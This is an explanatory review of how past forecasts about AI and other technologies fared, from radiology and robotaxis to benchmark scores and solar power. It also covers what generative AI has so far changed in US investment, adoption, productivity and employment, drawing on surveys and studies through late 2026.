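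The newer systems are better. In January 2026 *The Lancet* published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al.). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44%. The full results came just inside Hinton's longer deadline, though the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone.

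Even if AI cut the time radiologists spend reading images by 44%, the number of radiologists might not fall. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. The share spent on interpretation is probably higher for someone who mainly reads scans. At 36%, a 44% saving on every kind of image would reduce total working time by 16%. But radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If all their work grew in proportion, they would need 5% more time than in 2018, even with the AI saving (0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05).

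Cheaper and faster scans may cause part of that growth. When a Vancouver hospital switched from film to digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In the United States, which was going digital in the same years, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton's radiology forecast failed mostly because of barriers to putting the software to use. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to check every alert.

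These obstacles are starting to weaken in Europe. In September, the company Vara received certification for AI that can report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). In the United States, the breast-imaging specialist Wendie Berg thinks autonomous AI could lead to "dramatic shifts" in pay (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*). Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortfall of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this does not count against Hinton's forecast because technicians operate the scanners and do not diagnose patients.

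### Driverless cars by about 2020

Carmakers gave unusually specific dates for self-driving cars. In 2013 Nissan said it would have several commercially viable self-driving models ready by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised that ride-hailing services would use large numbers of its cars without steering wheels or pedals in 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis at large scale in 2019. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

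Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed the dates they had forecast for self-driving cars. Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was providing over 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. That was still small next to Uber, which was arranging roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide. In late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 cars, 1/400 of the number Musk had expected for 2020.

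The forecasts were wrong about how soon the cars would be dependable. Cars could already drive themselves impressively in demonstrations, but these reveal little about rare events such as fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. In 2016, the year of Ford's promise, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo did not pass 100 million driverless miles until 2025. Developers can learn from simulations and minor crashes much sooner, but a few hundred test cars could not have produced that much evidence about deaths by 2020.

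### Forecasts of capability that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published professional forecasters' predictions for four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from secondary-school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google researchers reported 50.3% on 30 June 2022, three years early.

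| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had little more than a few months of low MATH scores to extrapolate from. Google's team combined several improvements by training a large model on web pages and papers full of mathematics, having it write out its steps, and taking the most common of its many answers. The forecasters expected too much progress on the fourth benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. This resistance helps make a product dependable, so it matters more to the economy than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

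The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work because Mazeika and colleagues built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to the 41.3% that Anthropic reported in November 2026, which is equivalent to going from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months. No panel of forecasters had predicted the score, so the rise shows only that anyone who read the 2.5% as a lasting limit was wrong.

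A rise like this can suddenly make AI worth using. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and a client can first spend $80 to have AI attempt it and to check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. Trying AI first costs an average of $665 if it succeeds 2.5% of the time and $432 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 13%, so a forecaster who looked only at spending on AI would have seen little change until the score passed that point. Actual adoption will still lag, because clients have to find out which projects AI can do, and the index leaves out work that requires much discussion with the client.

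Forecasts about mathematics were too low again in 2026. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined answers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by around 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified it the next day. OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation, in October, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one proof would not show that the researchers were badly wrong, but solving several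 famous problems in one autumn is much stronger evidence that they were.

A computer can check a proof of this kind within days, so mathematicians did not have to wait years for trials, as doctors do. But the proofs have hardly any direct effect on economic output, because few companies needed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to sell their products.

### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power, which concerned adoption rather than capability, were too low for many years. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The IEA's projection implied growth of 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 35% a year.

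The IEA's projection was a scenario in which governments adopted no new policies, and several then subsidised solar heavily. But later editions still underestimated solar by assuming that annual installations would level off. Panel prices fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, and the lower prices attracted more buyers, which led to more production. Buyers also had little to reorganise, because solar electricity works with existing sockets.

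AI prices have fallen even faster than solar prices. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's figure of a 99% drop in 18 months. Solar prices took almost 40 years to fall that far, though the paper calls the comparison's starting points somewhat artificial. Solar is a good precedent for uses of AI held back mainly by price, and cautious forecasts for those uses will probably be too low. It is a poor precedent for AI in hospitals, where the price of software is a small part of the problem. Despite its growth, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

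### Do capability forecasts run low and job forecasts high?

The recent cases suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI models can do and overestimate their effect on jobs and output, though there are exceptions to both patterns. This would make sense, because a forecast about jobs depends on every step from a model's abilities to its economic effects, while a forecast about a test score depends only on the model's abilities.

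| Subject of the forecast | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| What machines can do | Chess champion by 1968, accurate translation by 1992, safe driverless cars by about 2020 | MATH scores for 2022, a Millennium Prize problem around 2050 |
| Use, jobs or output | Half of all jobs gone by 2027, no need for new radiologists | Solar capacity for 2030, Krugman's view of the internet |

Capability forecasts from the field's first decades were mostly too high, but some were too low. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a 1969 critique in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that simple neural networks would never be useful for real tasks. Neural networks are now the basis of almost all leading AI. More recent forecasts were too high for driving and too low for mathematics and exam questions. The tendency to forecast too low is strongest for computer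 tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much weaker for physical work and safety.

Benchmarks also leave more room for forecasts to be too low than too high. Researchers usually publish a new test when models do badly on it, and the record score cannot fall. When the MATH forecasters predicted 12.7%, the record was already 6.9%, so their forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low.

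The choice of which forecasts to retell can make predictions about jobs seem too high and predictions about AI's capability seem too low, even if forecasters have no bias. Suppose there are 100 forecasts about capability and 100 about jobs, with ten much too high and ten much too low in each group. Writers remember failed predictions of mass unemployment and surprising feats by machines, so they retell eight of the ten job forecasts that were too high but only two that were too low, and do the opposite for capability. In each group, readers then see four times as many errors in one direction as in the other, although the forecasts erred equally often in both. The same writers rarely list the problems AI has not solved, such as P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026.

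Histories of AI can leave out whole waves of forecasts. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies dealing in information might be committing commercial suicide if they did not invest in software agents, programs that act for their users. Three years later Nwana and a co-author conceded that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 illustrated histories of AI and found none that mentioned software agents as a boom. A forecaster who used those histories in 2026 to judge today's AI agents would have missed the most relevant precedent.

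Checking a complete set of forecasts avoids the bias of picking only examples that missed in one direction. Coelli and Borland tested nearly all of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations, and their results support the view that people read too much into estimates of job risk. Steinhardt reported results for all four benchmarks, including the one where the forecast was too high, and these support the view that capability forecasts were generally too low in 2021 and 2022. Neither set covers enough forecasters or years to establish a general rule.

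### Wrong or only early

A forecast was early if the event happened later than predicted but for the reason the forecaster gave. By that standard, Simon and Newell were early about chess. Japan's planners were early about machine translation, but they expected it to come from logical inference, and it came from neural networks. Ford and General Motors were early about driverless taxis but wrong about their own, which they gave up on before the business grew.

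Hinton's claim that AI would read images better than radiologists has come roughly true for some tasks, and Vara's certification is a sign that AI may replace them later than he predicted. It would be a stronger sign if Medicare decided to pay for scans that no doctor has read. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong whether or not AI eventually replaces them. A doctor who began a five- or six-year residency in 2016 finished in 2021 or 2022, during a shortage. Even if AI takes over the work in 2035, that doctor will have had more than a decade of well-paid employment.

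Critics can also dismiss a forecast too soon. *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs* summarises a US government study of 11 occupations that people thought AI threatened. They grew by an average of 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, and jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%. But Broady and colleagues found that employment of interpreters and translators fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while machine translation was improving quickly. The pandemic may explain part of the fall. Still, the growth up to 2018 was little help in predicting employment once the software was good enough for professional use.

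## What generative AI has changed in the economy since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on building generative AI, and people and firms have started using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses its computers, but construction alone doesn't make an accountant or a nurse more productive. Most forecasts were about the gains from using AI, but so far the effects of building it are much easier to find in the statistics.

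### Data centres, chips and share prices

US companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the economic effect of the part of this spending that exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. It compares runs of FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting, with and without the extra spending. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

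Imports explain most of the gap. If a company buys a $30,000 server and $27,000 goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $30,000 and imports by $27,000, so GDP rises by only $3,000. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went to imports and thought the true share could be higher. The Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, published the same month, put the share at about half, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). At that share, companies would have spent an extra 0.65% of GDP at home instead of about 0.33%, and Furman's estimate would be too low.

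Seven companies involved in the build-out account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and this has had about as large an effect on the economy as the construction. With this spending included, Furman's estimate rises to 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 points of unemployment. If the construction boom ended and the share price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

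Building AI has also had drawbacks for the rest of the economy. In Furman's model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though AI may not be the main reason. Data centres also compete with other buyers for chips. Consumer prices for a product group that includes computers and audio and video equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues found that such increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

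The spending will probably keep growing. Companies announced more than $1 trillion of new data centre projects in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. That would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms. But companies may not be able to build everything they have announced. For example, the wait for some of the gas turbines that power data centres has grown from two years to more than five.

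### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of AI adoption give very different answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) asked executives in four countries whether their firms used AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) asked US finance chiefs whether their companies had invested in it. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three more surveys. Gartner counts only organisations that have deployed AI agents.

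| What the survey measured | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that have deployed AI agents (Gartner) | 2026 | 17% |
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US companies that invested in AI (Baslandze and colleagues) | 2025 | 59% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
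| US labour force at firms that use AI (Atlanta Fed) | Late 2025 | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, and large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 74% of workers.

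The results also depend on the wording of the questions. The Census Bureau asks about use in the last two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues counted any of several technologies, including robotics, driverless vehicles and older kinds of machine learning, so their 69% covers more than generative AI. In their survey, 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

Adoption is growing quickly on every measure. The Census Bureau's figure was only 5% in February 2024. The share of US workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. In the UK, the share of firms using some form of AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025.

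### How much they use it

Most users spend little time with AI at work. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% did not use it at all, and only 7% used it more than five hours. US employees averaged about 1.8 hours. Carollo and colleagues report that only about 10% of workers use AI every day. They also report that firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and less in research and development.

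An employee who works 40 hours a week and uses AI for 1.8 of them gains the equivalent of 27 minutes, or 1.1% of the week, if they get a quarter more done in the time they use it. A much better AI model would increase this gain only slightly unless people also used it for more of their work. They are starting to do so. Among UK executives, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

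### Experiments with software developers

Software is a good place to look for large gains because programmers adopted AI early. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group an AI tool that suggests code. Developers with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, and less experienced developers gained the most.

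METR got the opposite result in early 2025, when 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR reported in February 2026 that tests with newer tools pointed towards a time saving, but it considered that estimate unreliable because some developers would not submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

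In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that such gains may not raise a whole company's output by as much, because of bottlenecks. *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, a review on the blog aleximas, adds that researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tool. Employees who must work out for themselves when AI helps may gain less.

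### What executives report about their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* is the broadest company-level survey of results. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions. Working with central banks and other institutions that already ran regular business surveys helped them reach senior people. The US and UK panels do not pay respondents, and recruiters verify respondents' jobs.

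About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they reported a productivity gain of 0.29% and almost no change in employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%.

Some of the nine in ten executives who reported no effect may have missed small gains. A 0.5% productivity gain from AI would be hard to notice among changes in prices, staff and customers. If most of them missed a gain of that size, the true average would be higher than 0.29%, but still well under 1%.

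Baslandze and colleagues surveyed about 750 US executives at almost the same time and found larger gains.

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | 2025 |
| Definition of productivity | Sales per employee | Output per worker, as executives judged it |
| Average gain so far | 0.29% | 1.8% |
| Gain implied by revenue and jobs | Not calculated | 0.6% |
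| Expected gain | 1.4% over three years | 3.0% in 2026 |

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers measured productivity. When Baslandze and colleagues asked how much AI had raised output per worker, the answer was 1.8%. When they asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, the answers implied a gain of only 0.6%. If AI helps a finance department finish its reports sooner, an executive may reasonably report higher productivity even though the company sells nothing more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, so 0.6% is the closer comparison.

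On that measure, at least three quarters of the companies in the US survey had no gain in 2025, so the two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Unrepresentative sampling does not explain the rest of the gap, because the two averages hardly changed when Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the US economy.

They think the gap between 1.8% and 0.6% is mostly a delay, and that better work will bring in revenue later. Executives' forecasts for 2026 fit this explanation, because they imply that revenue per worker will rise by 1.8%, the same as the gain in output the executives reported for 2025. But the executives may have overestimated the benefit, as METR's developers did. If revenue per worker rises as they predicted, delay becomes the more likely explanation.

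Small gains are unsurprising given how little most companies were spending. The median company in the US survey spent $2,000 on AI in 2025, which is about $17 per employee for a company of median size (118 employees). Median planned spending for 2026 was $35,000.

### National productivity

US productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s (Syverson, *Understanding AI and Productivity*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December the Bureau raised its estimate of annualised growth in that quarter from 3.6% to 4.9% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026), which would put growth over the year at about 2.4%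 if earlier quarters were unchanged. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the 4.9% is weak evidence of a new trend.

AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration in productivity, which began before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small. Carollo and colleagues found only a small effect of AI so far and conclude that the acceleration probably reflects earlier causes. Syverson mentions one possible cause, the many new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. The Economist adds another, tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is low in those industries, so the national average rises when workers leave them, even if nobody works any faster.

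AI could still be contributing to productivity growth now, in which case productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found such a relationship, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception is retailing, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retailing, but dropping the industry that fits worst can make many weak relationships look convincing.

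Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a few industries. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but each group's trend has been fairly steady over time, which does not suggest that AI has changed it.

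The most favourable evidence comes from the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing. Productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). AI may be making programmers more productive. But the sector also includes companies that rent out computing power, and a data centre full of expensive chips can earn a lot of revenue with few employees, so some of the increase may come from building AI rather than from using it.

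The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so its economic effect has to be estimated indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* attempts this using industry data. The main model's results suggest that AI raises productivity, but they are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### Jobs and young workers

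The effects on total employment also look small. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far, according to Fortune (2026). US employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and Reuters suggests that rising productivity could be one reason. Lower immigration could also explain slow job growth, because it leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

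Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to estimate that generative AI had caused a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their comparison allows for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in sales, but not for every other reason employers may have had to cut junior technical and office jobs.

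Such a fall can be serious for graduates but barely change national figures. If these young workers hold 2% of all jobs, a 16% fall in their employment reduces total employment by only 0.3%. It can also happen without layoffs. If ten junior employees leave a firm each year and it replaces only six, there are four fewer openings for people looking for a first job. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has affected young people mainly through slower hiring. UK executives expect about two thirds of future job reductions to come from hiring fewer people.

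Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment in Denmark up to 2024. Their result does not contradict the American one, because it covers workers in general and an earlier period. The industry model for the US national accounts is harder to reconcile with the American result, because it associates AI with a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers. Payroll records are the better evidence here, because they follow people whose age and occupation are known.

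Freelancers have no employer to protect them from a fall in demand, so AI may affect them sooner than employees. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Teutloff and co-authors, which found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%. Freelance work is a small part of the economy, but these changes may be an early sign of what will happen to similar salaried jobs.

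### Consumers and AI companies' revenue

Other figures suggest that generative AI is more than hype. In a 2025 survey that Carollo and colleagues cite, about half of US adults used AI outside work, mainly to find information and to write. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, many of them for free.

Businesses are also paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing in November. The twelvefold increase suggests that many customers found the product useful enough to buy far more than the small trial they might buy to keep up with fashion.

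Even so, this revenue is consistent with a small effect on national output. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP. If all its customers were in the United States and got value worth twice what they paid, that value would be about 0.4% of GDP. Other AI companies add to the total, but adding up all the companies' revenue would count some money twice, because some customers are software firms that resell AI inside their own products.

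### How much the national figures could hide

Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose it varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a technology adds d points a year, the number of years before its effect is twice as large as the statistical error is:

n = (2 ÷ d)²

A technology that adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth would be detectable after about two years, while one that adds 0.3 points would take 44 years to detect. After four years, the margin of error is still about one point either way, so the whole acceleration since mid-2022, from 1.5% to 2.2%, could be due to chance.

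As with Big Data, the national figures are good evidence against a very large effect so far, such as 1.5 points a year, but they are consistent with either a modest effect or none. An extra 0.7 points a year adds up to about 2.8% over four years. If the executives in *Firm Data on AI* are right that AI has raised productivity by 0.29%, it accounts for about a tenth of that 2.8%. Fortune cites an earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI could have raised productivity by 1.1%, which would be about two fifths. The higher figure is right only if workers use the time they save to produce more, rather than to take longer breaks or work more carefully.

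Today's figures, like the start of an adoption curve, are weak evidence of how large the effect will eventually be. Unmeasured investment, as in the J-curve, could also be holding measured productivity down. However, the small effects so far suggest that buying AI tools is not enough, since far more firms have adopted AI than have noticed a gain.

### Forecasts made since 2023

The table lists several well-known forecasts about generative AI whose target dates have now arrived. They come from the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey and the heads of three AI companies: Emad Mostaque, then at Stability AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table also includes Anthropic's revenue target for 2026, which Reuters reported in October 2025.

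| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, July 2023: most outsourced programmers in India will lose their jobs within two years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2023: world investment in AI will approach $200 billion | 2025 | Too low |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, but most companies saw no change in output |
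| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write essentially all code in a year | March 2026 | Missed for the industry |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can find new insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Met |
| Anthropic, October 2025: revenue will reach an annual rate of $20 billion to $26 billion | End of 2026 | Met early, and far too low |
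| Goldman Sachs, late 2023: AI will start to have a measurable effect on US GDP | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| McKinsey, June 2023: half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060 | About 2045 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023: AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth for ten years | Ten years after widespread adoption | Not yet due |
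| McKinsey, June 2023: generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy | No date | Potential estimate, so nobody can score it |

The forecasts of investment and revenue were too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Not all of it was for AI, but the total was twice what Goldman Sachs had expected for the whole world. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, more than two and a half times the top of its target range. Altman correctly forecast new insights, as the proofs of autumn 2026 showed.

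The forecasts about work and output were too early. India's technology industry employed about 5.4 million people when Mostaque made his forecast and about 5.8 million two years later. Amodei's forecasts about code came closer. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, which were among the most enthusiastic users of AI. But others adopted it more slowly than he had forecast, and even at Google, a leading AI developer, the share was still only about half in early 2026.

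These forecasts are famous, so the table cannot show how often forecasts about AI are right. Some of the verdicts also depend on how strictly one reads the forecasts. Most readers would have taken Altman's statement that agents "may" join the workforce as a prediction, but a defender could say that it described only a possibility and so cannot be proved wrong. At the end of that year, 89% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on productivity.

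Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year has a similar problem. It covers the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, but nobody has defined what share of firms or workers counts as widespread. If 41% of workers is enough, the period began by late 2025 and productivity growth should soon be far above 2.2%. If most firms must use AI for much of their work, the period has not begun. The bank's forecast of a measurable effect in 2027 is easier to check, but it also needs an agreed measure.

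Amodei's unemployment forecast has a specific number and covers the period from one to five years after it was made, which is May 2026 to May 2030. In July, Soto and colleagues described US unemployment as moderate by historical standards, so the forecast can come true only if unemployment rises steeply in less than four years.

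## How to make and check forecasts of economic change

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, so several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts instead. In most of these sets, fewer than half of the forecasts came true on time, and those about the economy did especially badly.

### The record of past forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the list. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined earlier American predictions. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, including reports by NASA and the United Nations. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored the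 predictions of well-known futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| Review | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | US predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight experts | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 long-term forecasts | Happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
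| Luu | 59 predictions by Kurzweil | True as written | 7% |

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so. The experts gave their lowest ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener probably expected at least 90 of the 100 forecasts to come true, because they listed less likely innovations separately.

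Of the 91 economic forecasts that Mullins checked, 17 were right (19%), compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. Most of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises or models, but forecasts made with these methods were more accurate on other subjects. If the economic forecasts had matched each method's overall accuracy, about 35% would have been right. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

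*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon clearly did. Numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Mullins also found that 48% of dates forecast from numerical trends were correct, compared with 16% of those from expert opinion.

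Fye and colleagues found that forecasts for the near future were more accurate, but Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than twenty. Mullins left out forecasts for less than ten years ahead, which may account for most of the difference. The scoring rule was also more lenient for distant dates because it allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine.

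Both studies found that predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. But Mullins could calculate the timing error only for events that had happened, which excluded 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Many of those were probably overshoots, so forecasts may still overshoot more often than not.

The evidence does not support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method was better than random guessing, which would have been right an estimated 21% of the time. Mullins tested only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and expert opinion passed this test with a success rate below 21%.

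### Why reviewers reach different verdicts

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was more positive about futurists than Luu. He asked the research group Arb to check predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought seriously about technology but were not famous merely for having been right. Luu reviewed different people and also objected to the scoring. Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Arb also gave credit for some statements that something "may well" happen, and Luu would not score these at all.

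The way a reviewer scores near misses and vague predictions can greatly change a forecaster's success rate. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 were right, 30 were near misses and 40 were wrong. The success rate is 60% if near misses count as right, 43% if the reviewer leaves them out and 30% if they count as wrong. If ten of the correct predictions said only that something "may well" happen, a strict reviewer would count near misses as wrong and exclude those ten, leaving 20 right out of 90, or 22%.

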